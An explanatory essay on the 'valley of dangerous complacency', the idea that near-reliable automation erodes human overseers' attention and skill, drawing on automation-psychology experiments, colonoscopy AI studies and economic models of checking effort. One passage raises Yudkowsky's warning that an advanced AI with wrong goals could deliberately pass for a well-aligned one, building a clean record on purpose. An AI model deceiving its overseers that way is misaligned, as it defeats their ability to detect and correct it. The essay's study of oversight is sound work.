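# The valley of dangerous complacency: AI reliable enough to lower our guard

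## Yudkowsky's robotic car and what the idea claims

The valley of dangerous complacency is a range of reliability in which a machine works well enough that people stop watching it closely, but fails often enough that they should keep watching. The name comes from a short entry on the website Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The idea applies wherever a person stands by to correct an automated system, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot, an operator oversees a chemical plant, or a user approves a software agent's actions. Psychologists who study automation knew about the problem long before Yudkowsky named it.

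Arbital's makers meant it as a successor to Wikipedia, and they filled it mostly with mathematics and AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend. They gave the project up in 2017. In 2025 the team behind the discussion site LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages there. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, which explains the move, credits Yudkowsky with about a quarter of a million words. Indirect evidence is consistent with Yudkowsky having written the entry in 2017 or a little earlier. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the alignment writing to about 2015 to 2017, with Yudkowsky first among several contributors. An online bibliography lists the page directly above the entry in Arbital's hierarchy as Yudkowsky (2017), *AI safety mindset*.

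### Three cars

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* defines the valley as the case where a system "works often enough that you let down your guard around it" but is "still dangerous enough that full vigilance is required". Yudkowsky illustrates this with three robotic cars, each with a person in the driver's seat. One car makes the correct decision 99% of the time. Its driver has to grab the wheel every day, and so stays alert and in practice. Another is correct 100% of the time, so its driver can safely relax. The car in between is correct 99.99% of the time, and its driver has to intervene on one day in 100. Watching it is unrewarding and it seems safe, so the driver becomes less alert and gets out of practice, and after a couple of months the car crashes.

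In this example, the driver is the overseer, the person who watches a system and is meant to catch its errors. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before anyone corrects them, and reliability is 1 − e. The miss rate, m, is the share of those errors that the overseer fails to catch in time. Harm depends on the uncaught failure rate, e × m, which is the share of decisions that are wrong and not corrected in time.

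Yudkowsky's figures imply that the car makes about 100 decisions a day, though he does not state this. At that rate, one error in 10,000 decisions means an error on about one day in 100. The 99% car errs about once a day, which matches the driver's daily grab at the wheel. If errors are independent and every uncorrected error causes a crash, an unwatched 99.99% car gets through n days without crashing with probability 0.9999^(100n), or roughly 0.99^n.

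| Car | Error rate (e) | Expected rescues in 60 days | Chance of a crash within 60 days if nobody watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 60 | practically certain |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median wait for a crash in the middle car is 69 days, so "a couple of months" is about right, with nearly even odds of a crash by then. The chance of a crash within a year is 97%. These times are counted from when the driver stops watching altogether, so a driver whose attention fades gradually would last somewhat longer.

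The same numbers show why relaxing feels reasonable. A perfect car is certain to go 60 days without an error, and the 99.99% car has a 55% chance of doing so. Two months without an error therefore less than doubles the odds that the car is perfect rather than 99.99% reliable. It does rule out the 99% car, which has practically no chance of such a run. The driver is right to conclude that the car is much better than one that errs daily, but has learned very little about whether it is safe to leave unsupervised.

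Yudkowsky names two losses, one of attention and one of driving skill. A driver who has stopped paying attention may not notice that the car is heading for a wall, and one who has lost skill may notice but be unable to steer away. Both losses raise the miss rate, but a loud alarm would help only with the first.

### The shape of the valley

The word "valley" comes from robotics. In *The Uncanny Valley*, the authorised translation of an essay published in Japanese in 1970, Mori (2012) plotted people's affinity for a robot against its likeness to a human being. An industrial robot arm sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs sits some way up the first hill. The curve then drops steeply, and near the bottom is a realistic prosthetic hand, which looks real but feels cold and limp in a handshake. A healthy person is on the second peak. Mori began by remarking that people tend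 to assume all relations are like the one between a car's accelerator and its speed, where more of one always brings more of the other. In Yudkowsky's valley, safety falls as reliability improves, before rising again, although people make the same assumption and expect every gain in reliability to be a gain in safety.

Yudkowsky's valley differs from Mori's in what the person inside it can feel. Mori's valley consists of a feeling. Someone who shakes the artificial hand recoils, and Mori thought this eeriness was part of an instinct for self-preservation. The driver of the 99.99% car feels no such unease, because comfort keeps rising while safety falls. The prosthetic hand also repels at first touch, whereas the car is safest on the first day, when the driver is still wary and in practice, and grows dangerous over weeks. How deep a given driver is in the valley therefore depends on more than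 the car's reliability. Neither curve was plotted from measurements. Mori offered a hypothesis, and Yudkowsky's curve rests on three imagined cars.

The entry makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that people watch a more reliable system less well, so m rises as e falls. The strong claim is that m can rise so much that e × m rises too, and more harm gets through than before. The valley depends on the strong claim, because without it harm would still fall as reliability improved, only more slowly than the error rate. Yudkowsky's definition requires only the weak claim, since a system can tempt its overseer into carelessness, and need full vigilance, while still doing less harm than the worse system it replaced. Yudkowsky makes the strong claim in the comparison to Mori, writing that "a 99.99% reliable system can be worse than a 99% reliable one". The second car's error rate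 is 100 times lower than the first's, so the miss rate must rise by more than a factor of 100 for the second car to do more harm. It does in the story, where the first driver catches every error and the second, in the end, catches none.

### From the car to advanced AI

The entry's main connection to AI is its place under a longer Arbital page, *AI safety mindset*, on how designers should think. There, Yudkowsky asks designers to begin with "How does this break?" rather than how the design might succeed. The model is cryptography, where experts presume that a new scheme is broken until it has survived sustained attack. Designers should therefore treat even an exotic failure as a major bug. Yudkowsky writes that if a space probe's operating system would crash when the planets lined up perfectly, NASA's engineers would fix it rather than reason that the planets are unlikely to line up during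 the mission. The crash matters because it shows that something is wrong with the design. A driver lulled by the 99.99% car instead assumes that a rare fault is a minor one.

One commenter on that page objected that attention is limited. Many existing proposals for controlling AI already have ordinary defects that would make them unworkable, such as making a system a hundred times as expensive to run, and effort spent on exotic failures leaves less for those defects. The objection also applies to the cars, because the driver of the 99% car has to stay fully vigilant every day, and the story leaves out that effort.

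The entry's only example is the car, and readers have to fill in several steps of the argument themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities across the range of human tasks, comes up only in a one-line summary of the entry on Arbital's parent page. In that summary, the AGI works often enough that people let down their guard, "but it still has bugs".

A driver can see the wall coming, but whoever oversees an advanced AI may be unable to tell a wrong decision from a right one. In that case the miss rate is high from the start, and complacency can do less to raise it. The arithmetic also treats errors as random accidents. Replying to a critic on the parent page, Yudkowsky warned that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pass for one with the right goal. A long clean record from such a system would be even weaker evidence than the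 driver's two quiet months, since the system would have produced it on purpose. The parent page also concerns designs where failure is catastrophic and problems can't be left to be fixed after something breaks. If a single uncaught error is unacceptable, it matters less which of two unreliable systems lets fewer through, and the weak claim is worrying enough even without the strong one.

### Older statements of the problem

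Yudkowsky cites no research on automation, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described both of the driver's losses more than thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something abnormal happens. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator can make the process oscillate around its target instead of bringing it there smoothly, and then has trouble telling whether the readings reflect a fault or a clumsy correction. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal. The operator also lacks knowledge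 of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act quickly has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She added that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period, which is almost exactly the weak claim. Alarms don't solve the problem, because someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

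One of Bainbridge's points applies more closely to advanced AI than the car example does. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible when the computer is used because human judgement was not good enough.

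She warned that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them, but she did not make the stronger claim that better automation brings more accidents. She did report one study, published by Ephrath in 1980, in which performance was worse with a computer's help, but the cause was close to the reverse of complacency. The operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

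A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's entry links to Macroresilience's *People Make Poor Monitors for Computers* (2011), a later blog essay on the same theme. The essay draws on Bainbridge through the psychologist James Reason, and its main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The flight computer lost its airspeed data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode called alternate law, in which a pilot can stall the aircraft. A US Airways instructor said that none of the airline's 17 aircraft of that type had ever been in this mode. The co-pilot responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the stick, the opposite of what was needed.

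The crash fits the half of Yudkowsky's story about skill much better than the half about attention. The autopilot had handed over control, so the trouble lay more in what the crew could do and understand than in whether they were watching. Training and software also contributed. Airlines had trained pilots to answer a stall warning by adding power without losing height, and when the co-pilot briefly pushed the stick forward, a software quirk set the warning off again. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University whom Macroresilience quotes, states the weak claim more directly, saying that errors become harder to detect and recover from as reliability approaches 100% without reaching it. The blogger adds that people then read each failure as human error and automate further, which leaves the next operators with even less practice.

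In 2020 a robotics researcher used a very similar phrase, the "valley of AI trust", without mentioning Yudkowsky. In Caches to Caches' *Valley of AI Trust*, it means a dip in overall safety that follows when people adopt automation too early, which amounts to the strong claim. The researcher recalls a prediction that society would accept self-driving cars only once they were a thousand times less deadly per hour than human drivers, and notes that the relatively widespread use of Tesla's Autopilot has already contradicted it. The researcher blames hype and buyers' ignorance of where these systems fail. More candid advertising would help those buyers, but it would do less for Yudkowsky's driver, who relaxes because the car has driven well day after day.

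## How reliability wears down attention and skill

Checking a machine takes effort, and a check helps only if the machine is failing at the time. If p is the chance that a check finds a failure, L the harm it would then prevent and c the effort it takes, the check is worth making when p × L is greater than c. From the 99% car to the 99.99% car, p falls by a factor of 100 while c stays the same. Some relaxation is therefore sensible, unless the harm at stake is very large.

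Overseers have to estimate p from experience and, like the driver after two quiet months, come to trust the machine before they can rule out a rare failure. Meanwhile, other tasks compete for their attention, and attending to those tasks is useful more often than checking a working machine again. Once overseers stop intervening, they no longer practice the skills they would need to intervene. The weak claim requires only the lapse of attention, which psychologists have tested repeatedly since the late 1980s. Direct evidence that AI erodes skill is newer and much more limited.

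### Experiments on monitoring

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and so missing some of them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine consistently detected either about 88% of malfunctions or little more than half. For others, its reliability switched between a low and a high level every ten minutes.

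Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, regardless of the automation's reliability.

This supports the weak claim only indirectly. When the routine's reliability was constant, people monitored it poorly whether it caught 88% of malfunctions or barely half, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. On Yudkowsky's account, a routine that missed almost half of the malfunctions should have kept people alert. Its steady performance seems to have lowered their guard, since people who saw the routine's performance change kept checking it. Other experiments did find an effect of reliability itself. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the study in 2004 and found worse monitoring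 at the higher constant level. In 1993, May and colleagues had found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

Failures recurred throughout these sessions, so some researchers gave participants a single failure to find. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), only about half of the participants doing several tasks at once caught it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. When reliability was higher, trust was higher and monitoring was worse, as the weak claim predicts. Monitoring also declined as people gained experience with the system, and it was worse on displays that took more thought to read.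 The dissertation behind the article, Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), also reports that participants who trusted the system more were worse monitors overall, but this correlation between people cannot show that trust made them careless.

Drivers behave similarly. In 1999 Dick de Waard and colleagues put 20 people in a simulated automated highway system, in which computer-controlled cars travel in closely spaced platoons. In one ride the automation failed, and the driver had to take control of the speed to avoid driving right up to another vehicle. Half of the drivers did nothing, de Waard reported in a later lecture, *Automatisch rijden*. With 20 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 27% to 73%. The experiment also included rides with a gap of only a quarter of a second between cars, so some drivers may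 not have seen a shrinking gap as a fault.

In a study described in Rice Magazine's *Attention, Drivers!*, Eric Greenlee of Texas Tech University, Pat DeLucia of Rice University and colleagues had 60 licensed drivers sit in a simulated automated car and watch for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections and jutting into their lane. The drivers' accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, and it fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. The researchers had told them that the car could not detect these hazards, so misplaced trust in its hazard detection is a poor explanation. DeLucia suggested that people get used to the car doing the driving, but also cited earlier research showing that people are bad at watching for rare events and get worse with time, as Bainbridge had argued about plant operators. The study is evidence that attention fades with time, but it does not show how much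 reliability matters, because the car could not catch these hazards for any of the drivers.

### Attention moved elsewhere

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected to find complacency but did not. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours, looking for conflicts, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had a computer aid that announced conflicts. The researchers programmed it to miss two, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Each session had 24 conflicts, so the aid was about 92% reliable. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40.

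The aided students did take longer to respond to the first miss, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1 for the unaided students. By the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that reliance would instead grow during the session. Both groups failed only on conflicts near the end, which looks more like fatigue than complacency. The early delay still matters, because in a car, a response 14 seconds later would come too late.

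The students' only task was to monitor the screen, and participants with a single task in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues also caught nearly everything. Thackray and Touchstone had also told the aided group that acting as a backup to the computer was an important part of the job, and they suspected that the students took this seriously.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Parasuraman co-wrote, treats complacency as a matter of where attention goes. In the experiments it covers, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. People who are steering by hand and balancing fuel attend to those tasks because they visibly need it, and the automated task gets whatever attention is left. Laziness would not explain why people with only the monitoring task do so much better than people with three tasks.

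Long watching is tiring even when no other task competes for attention. Greenlee and DeLucia's drivers had only the road to watch and still missed hazards. Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students took 19.8 seconds on average to spot a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Someone in a nearly reliable car has to cope with both the tedium and the temptation to do something else.

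The review also concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The attention account suggests that practice fails because people can already detect the failures, as they do when monitoring is their only task. Practice mostly gives them more time with automation that works, and so more reason to think that checking it is not worth the effort. The decline with experience that Bailey and Scerbo found fits this explanation. The review draws a more pessimistic conclusion about automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It finds that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias.

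Some safety researchers object to the word "complacency". Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it belongs to a "folk model", which relabels what it is supposed to explain. An investigator finds that a pilot missed something, calls the pilot complacent, then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. The label fits any such failure after the fact, so no evidence could count against it.

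This argument is strong against accident investigations but weaker against the experiments, which compare detection rates under different conditions and can contradict the researchers' prediction, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. A harder problem for the experiments is the standard of comparison. Someone who looks at a gauge at the best intervals, given their other tasks, will still miss a failure that comes and goes between looks. To establish complacency, an experimenter has to measure how often people look and work out how often they should have looked. Detection rates alone can show that people miss more failures, which is enough to support the weak claim, but they can't show that the overseer did anything wrong.

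### Evidence of lost skill

Bainbridge's other point, that unused skill decays, is harder to test because it requires measuring people's unaided work before and after they start using a machine. Colonoscopy makes this possible. An endoscopist inspects the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

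*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the tool was active on some days and off on others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change and the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to let people get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

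The AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may have changed partway through the study. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier results had been partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. Examinations done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived (though not significantly), whereas randomised trials of such tools usually find an increase. Either the AI made up for only part of what the endoscopists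 had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue, when ruling out other effects of time, that such people's skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to the driver's loss of attention. In a letter responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can count on the AI's marks may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only where hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a reply, Budzyń and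 two co-authors cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, but they describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the initial rate.

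Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the cause is more likely to be a habit of looking less carefully than a lost skill, although the Norwegians could also have regained skill through practice in the third phase. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, and the Polish study found no change in advanced adenomas, so both results would fit a decline in finding only small growths. The less experienced Norwegians were also still learning, which could have hidden a decline. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, so a drop that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller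 one is plausible.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, relies on the Polish study for its evidence of lost skill and classifies such evidence as a signal that still needs testing. The Norwegian trial weakens the case for lost skill, which is now considerably weaker than the case for lost attention.

### Failures too rare to study

Nearly all the evidence on attention comes from laboratories, where failures are far more common than in the systems that cause most concern. In the more reliable condition of the 1993 flight simulation, the automation missed about one malfunction in eight. Yudkowsky's middle car errs on one day in 100, so an experimenter would need almost three years to observe how a driver handled ten errors. Giving each participant a single failure comes closer to real conditions, but it yields only one yes-or-no result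 per person, and the failure still occurs within a few hours of the person first using the system.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Frequent failures remind participants to keep checking, so people who oversee more reliable systems may do worse. But pilots may do better than students at a desktop computer, because they have long training and their own lives at stake. A laboratory session is also too short to cover the weeks in which Yudkowsky's driver relaxes, or the years over which a professional's unused skill might fade. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definitive answers might require long field studies, with rare failures introduced into real or highly realistic work. The colonoscopy studies come from real work, but they measure how well doctors perform with the AI switched off, not how often they catch its mistakes when it is on.

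## When a more reliable system is less safe

A more reliable system is less safe only if the overseer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the system's error rate falls. Halving the errors, for example, does harm only if the miss rate more than doubles. The 99.99% car makes 100 times fewer errors than the 99% car, so its driver's miss rate would have to be more than 100 times higher. Even if that driver misses every error, the 99% car is safer only if its driver misses fewer than 1%.

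Suppose the driver of the 99.99% car has stopped watching altogether, so it crashes once every 100 days on average. How often the 99% car crashes depends on its driver.

| Share of errors the 99% car's driver misses | Average days between crashes in the 99% car | Safer car | Reliability at which an unwatched car would be equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% car, by a factor of 10 | 99.999% |
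| 1% | 100 | neither | 99.99% |
| 5% | 20 | 99.99% car, by a factor of 5 | 99.95% |

The last column shows the far edge of the valley. Past that point, a car whose driver is asleep is still safer than the supervised 99% car. The valley is wide only if people oversee the 99% car almost perfectly.

People in laboratory studies have rarely monitored automation that well while doing several tasks at once. In the 1993 flight simulation, they missed 18% of failures when the automation's reliability varied and 67% when it was constant, less than a fourfold rise. The simulation compared varying with constant reliability, not low with high, but it gives a sense of scale, since someone who already misses 18% of failures can miss at most 5.6 times as many. A driver may start from a much lower miss rate, because a car heading for a wall is hard to overlook.

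Small improvements meet the condition more easily. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of a person and an AI looking for the same hazards. If the person is 80% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate, 8% of hazards get past both of them. With a 70% accurate AI, this falls to 6%. The calculation assumes that the person's accuracy stays fixed, which contradicts the weak claim. If the person's accuracy fell below about 73% as the AI improved, the pair would miss more hazards than before.

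### Worse errors and more decisions

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. If h is the average harm done by an uncaught error, expected harm per decision is e × m × h, so a more reliable system does more harm only if m × h rises by a larger factor than e falls. For the driver who misses 5% of the 99% car's errors, switching to a 99.99% car and not watching it multiplies the miss rate by 20 and divides the error rate by 100. The switch does more harm only if the remaining errors are, on average, more than five times as bad. That could happen if developers fixed the frequent, minor faults first and left the rare, serious ones.

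The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, which raises m even if the overseer is just as attentive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign of failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Rarity also makes errors harder to catch, since human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes in arguing for limits on how much AI output reaches human reviewers.

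*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that total harm depends on the number of decisions. If AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Each decision has become safer, so this is different from Yudkowsky's valley. The two problems could easily occur together, since people give more work to a system they trust.

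### Models of a person deciding whether to check

Economists have worked out when better AI would lead a rational person to check too little. In Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer has both a worker and an AI look for the right choice. The AI finds it with probability E, at no effort. The worker's chance of finding it depends on effort, which the worker pays for, and that effort makes a difference only when the AI fails. With the paper's simplest effort cost, the worker's best response is to put in enough effort to succeed with probability 1 − E. If worker and employer want the same choice, the employer's payoff is

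E + (1 − E)²

The first term covers cases where the AI succeeds, and the second covers cases where it fails and the worker succeeds. The payoff is 1 at E = 0, falls to 0.75 at E = 0.5 and returns to 1 at E = 1, so an employer in this position would prefer no AI to any imperfect one.

This is a valley, but its location doesn't match Yudkowsky's example of cars. In the report's notation, the AI's failure rate e is 1 − E. The worker's miss rate is 1 − e, so the rate of uncaught failures is e × (1 − e), which is highest when the AI is right half the time. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% cuts that rate by a factor of 99, because the worker with the 99% AI has already almost stopped trying.

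The size of the valley also depends on the assumption that the worker always finds the right choice without AI. If a smaller reward led the unaided worker to succeed only 80% of the time, the same equations would give a payoff of E + 0.8(1 − E)². As E rises from 0, this payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.69, then returns to 0.8 when E reaches 0.75. If the unaided worker succeeds half the time or less, every improvement in the AI raises the payoff. Athey and colleagues show more generally that the employer always prefers a better AI if the AI's quality has a small enough effect on the worker's effort, or if the worker's preferred choices are of little enough use to the employer.

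Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* derives a similar curve in a different way. A recruiter sees a machine's estimate of whether a candidate is good, and can either act on it or find out for certain at a cost C. A correct decision is worth 1, so the recruiter checks only when the chance that the estimate is wrong exceeds C. If the machine is useless, the recruiter checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. A perfect machine needs no checking. In between, the estimate sometimes seems certain enough to act on but is wrong, so accuracy is U-shaped in the machine's precision. This model again assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. If the person is fallible, Dell'Acqua expects a J-shape, in which accuracy still dips but a very good machine leads to better decisions than the person would make alone.

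Dell'Acqua's rule also limits how deep the valley can be. The recruiter skips a check only when the chance of error is below C, so the overall share of wrong decisions must also stay below C. The person doing the checking doesn't lose from a better machine. In the simplest version of the model by Athey and colleagues, the worker's payoff after subtracting effort rises steadily from 0.5 with no AI to 1 with a perfect one, even while the employer's is falling. The loss falls on people like the employer, who want correct decisions but don't do the work of checking them.

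*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) includes a case in which a worker's effort collapses once the AI's reliability passes a threshold. The AI either does the whole task or contributes nothing, and the worker must choose an effort level before knowing which. Doing the task by hand takes effort worth a share c of its value. The worker does everything by hand if the AI's reliability is at or below 1 − c, and nothing if it is higher. If c is 0.1%, the threshold is 99.9%. A worker with a 99% reliable AI therefore does all the work and no tasks fail, while a worker with a 99.99% reliable AI does none of it and one task in 10,000 fails.

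This reproduces the story of the cars only if the cost of effort is between 0.01% and 1% of what is at stake in each decision. For a driver, the stake is a crash. An unwatched 99.99% car has a 1% chance of crashing every day, and hardly anyone who knew that would stop watching just to rest. Yudkowsky's driver must therefore be misjudging the risk, or losing attention despite knowing it. The rational models better fit an employee checking documents, who suffers little from a mistake.

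In Aouad and colleagues' model, the loss disappears if workers can see that the AI has failed before deciding how hard to work, so the danger comes from errors that look like successes. The researchers also find a slower loss through declining skill. If skill grows with effort and fades quickly without it, even a fully reliable AI can lower long-run output as it takes over more work, because fewer workers stay highly skilled. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workforce that learns from handling the AI's failures. As failures become rarer, people have to work a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill constant, and for radiologists that share is above nine in ten in the model. This result depends on people learning less from checking correct outputs than from handling failures. If they learned just as much, the required share would not depend on the AI's reliability.

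*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who differ in how well they check the AI's answers. Each worker does a task by hand, passes on the AI's answer unchecked, or delegates and checks. In the main example, a person working by hand succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Raising the AI's success rate to 70% leads some workers who are fast but poor at checking to switch from manual work to unchecked delegation, so their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Workers who check well can gain from the same AI. As in the other models, the loss requires a conflict of interest. If the employer and the worker had the same stakes, including effort, introducing the AI could not leave the employer worse off.

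An employer might try to remove the conflict by paying for accurate work. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) write the accuracy of checked output as 1 − e × m, where e is the AI's error rate and m is the checker's miss rate. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to keep a worker checking grows at least as fast as 1/e. When the AI's reliability rises from 99% to 99.99%, that minimum rises 100-fold. More complex payments based on accuracy may grow more slowly, but still without limit. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. A firm facing such costs may sensibly choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or drop human oversight and accept occasional failures.

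### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters were randomly given an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, a perfect one, or no AI. Those given an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback. The analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

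Adding each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI gives these results:

| Recruiters' AI | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls). Recruiters with the perfect AI did best on both measures, so accuracy did not simply fall as the AI improved.

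The evidence on effort is firmer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. The 85% group took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference came from the worse AI slowing people down. The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" is misleading here, because the better AI did not make people quicker or more careless than they were on their own.

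In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws a very different lesson from the same data by comparing the recruiters' results with those of the AI alone. The 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it lowered that to about 74%. Recruiters with the 75% AI did almost no better than that AI would have done alone. Collins would leave simple predictions like these to the AI.

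Collins also doubts the difference between the two groups would replicate. The descriptions that recruiters read differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have caused the effect, and Collins suspects the numbers did not. A weak treatment combined with a p-value close to 0.05 is a common sign of a result that won't hold up, though Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

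The recruiters' results show a gap in the e × m condition. An overseer who only corrects errors can't do worse than the machine alone, but the recruiters with the 85% AI did, because they also overturned correct recommendations. The follow rates and accuracy figures together imply that they caught about half of the AI's errors and overturned about 22% of its correct recommendations, while the 75% group caught about 95% and overturned about 31%. Missed errors would then have risen from about 1% of decisions with the 75% AI to 7% with the 85% AI, as the strong claim predicts. These estimates are rough, and 95% is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. Even if the estimates are right, fewer wrong interventions almost cancelled out the extra misses.

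A valley can therefore occur only if the overseer can improve on the machine's decisions. The models by Athey and colleagues and by Dell'Acqua meet this condition by assuming that a person who tries hard enough is always right. The driver of the 99% car meets it too, since any alert driver can see a wall. But a recruiter who is right 72% of the time, working with an AI that is right 85% of the time, would have done better by following the AI without thinking.

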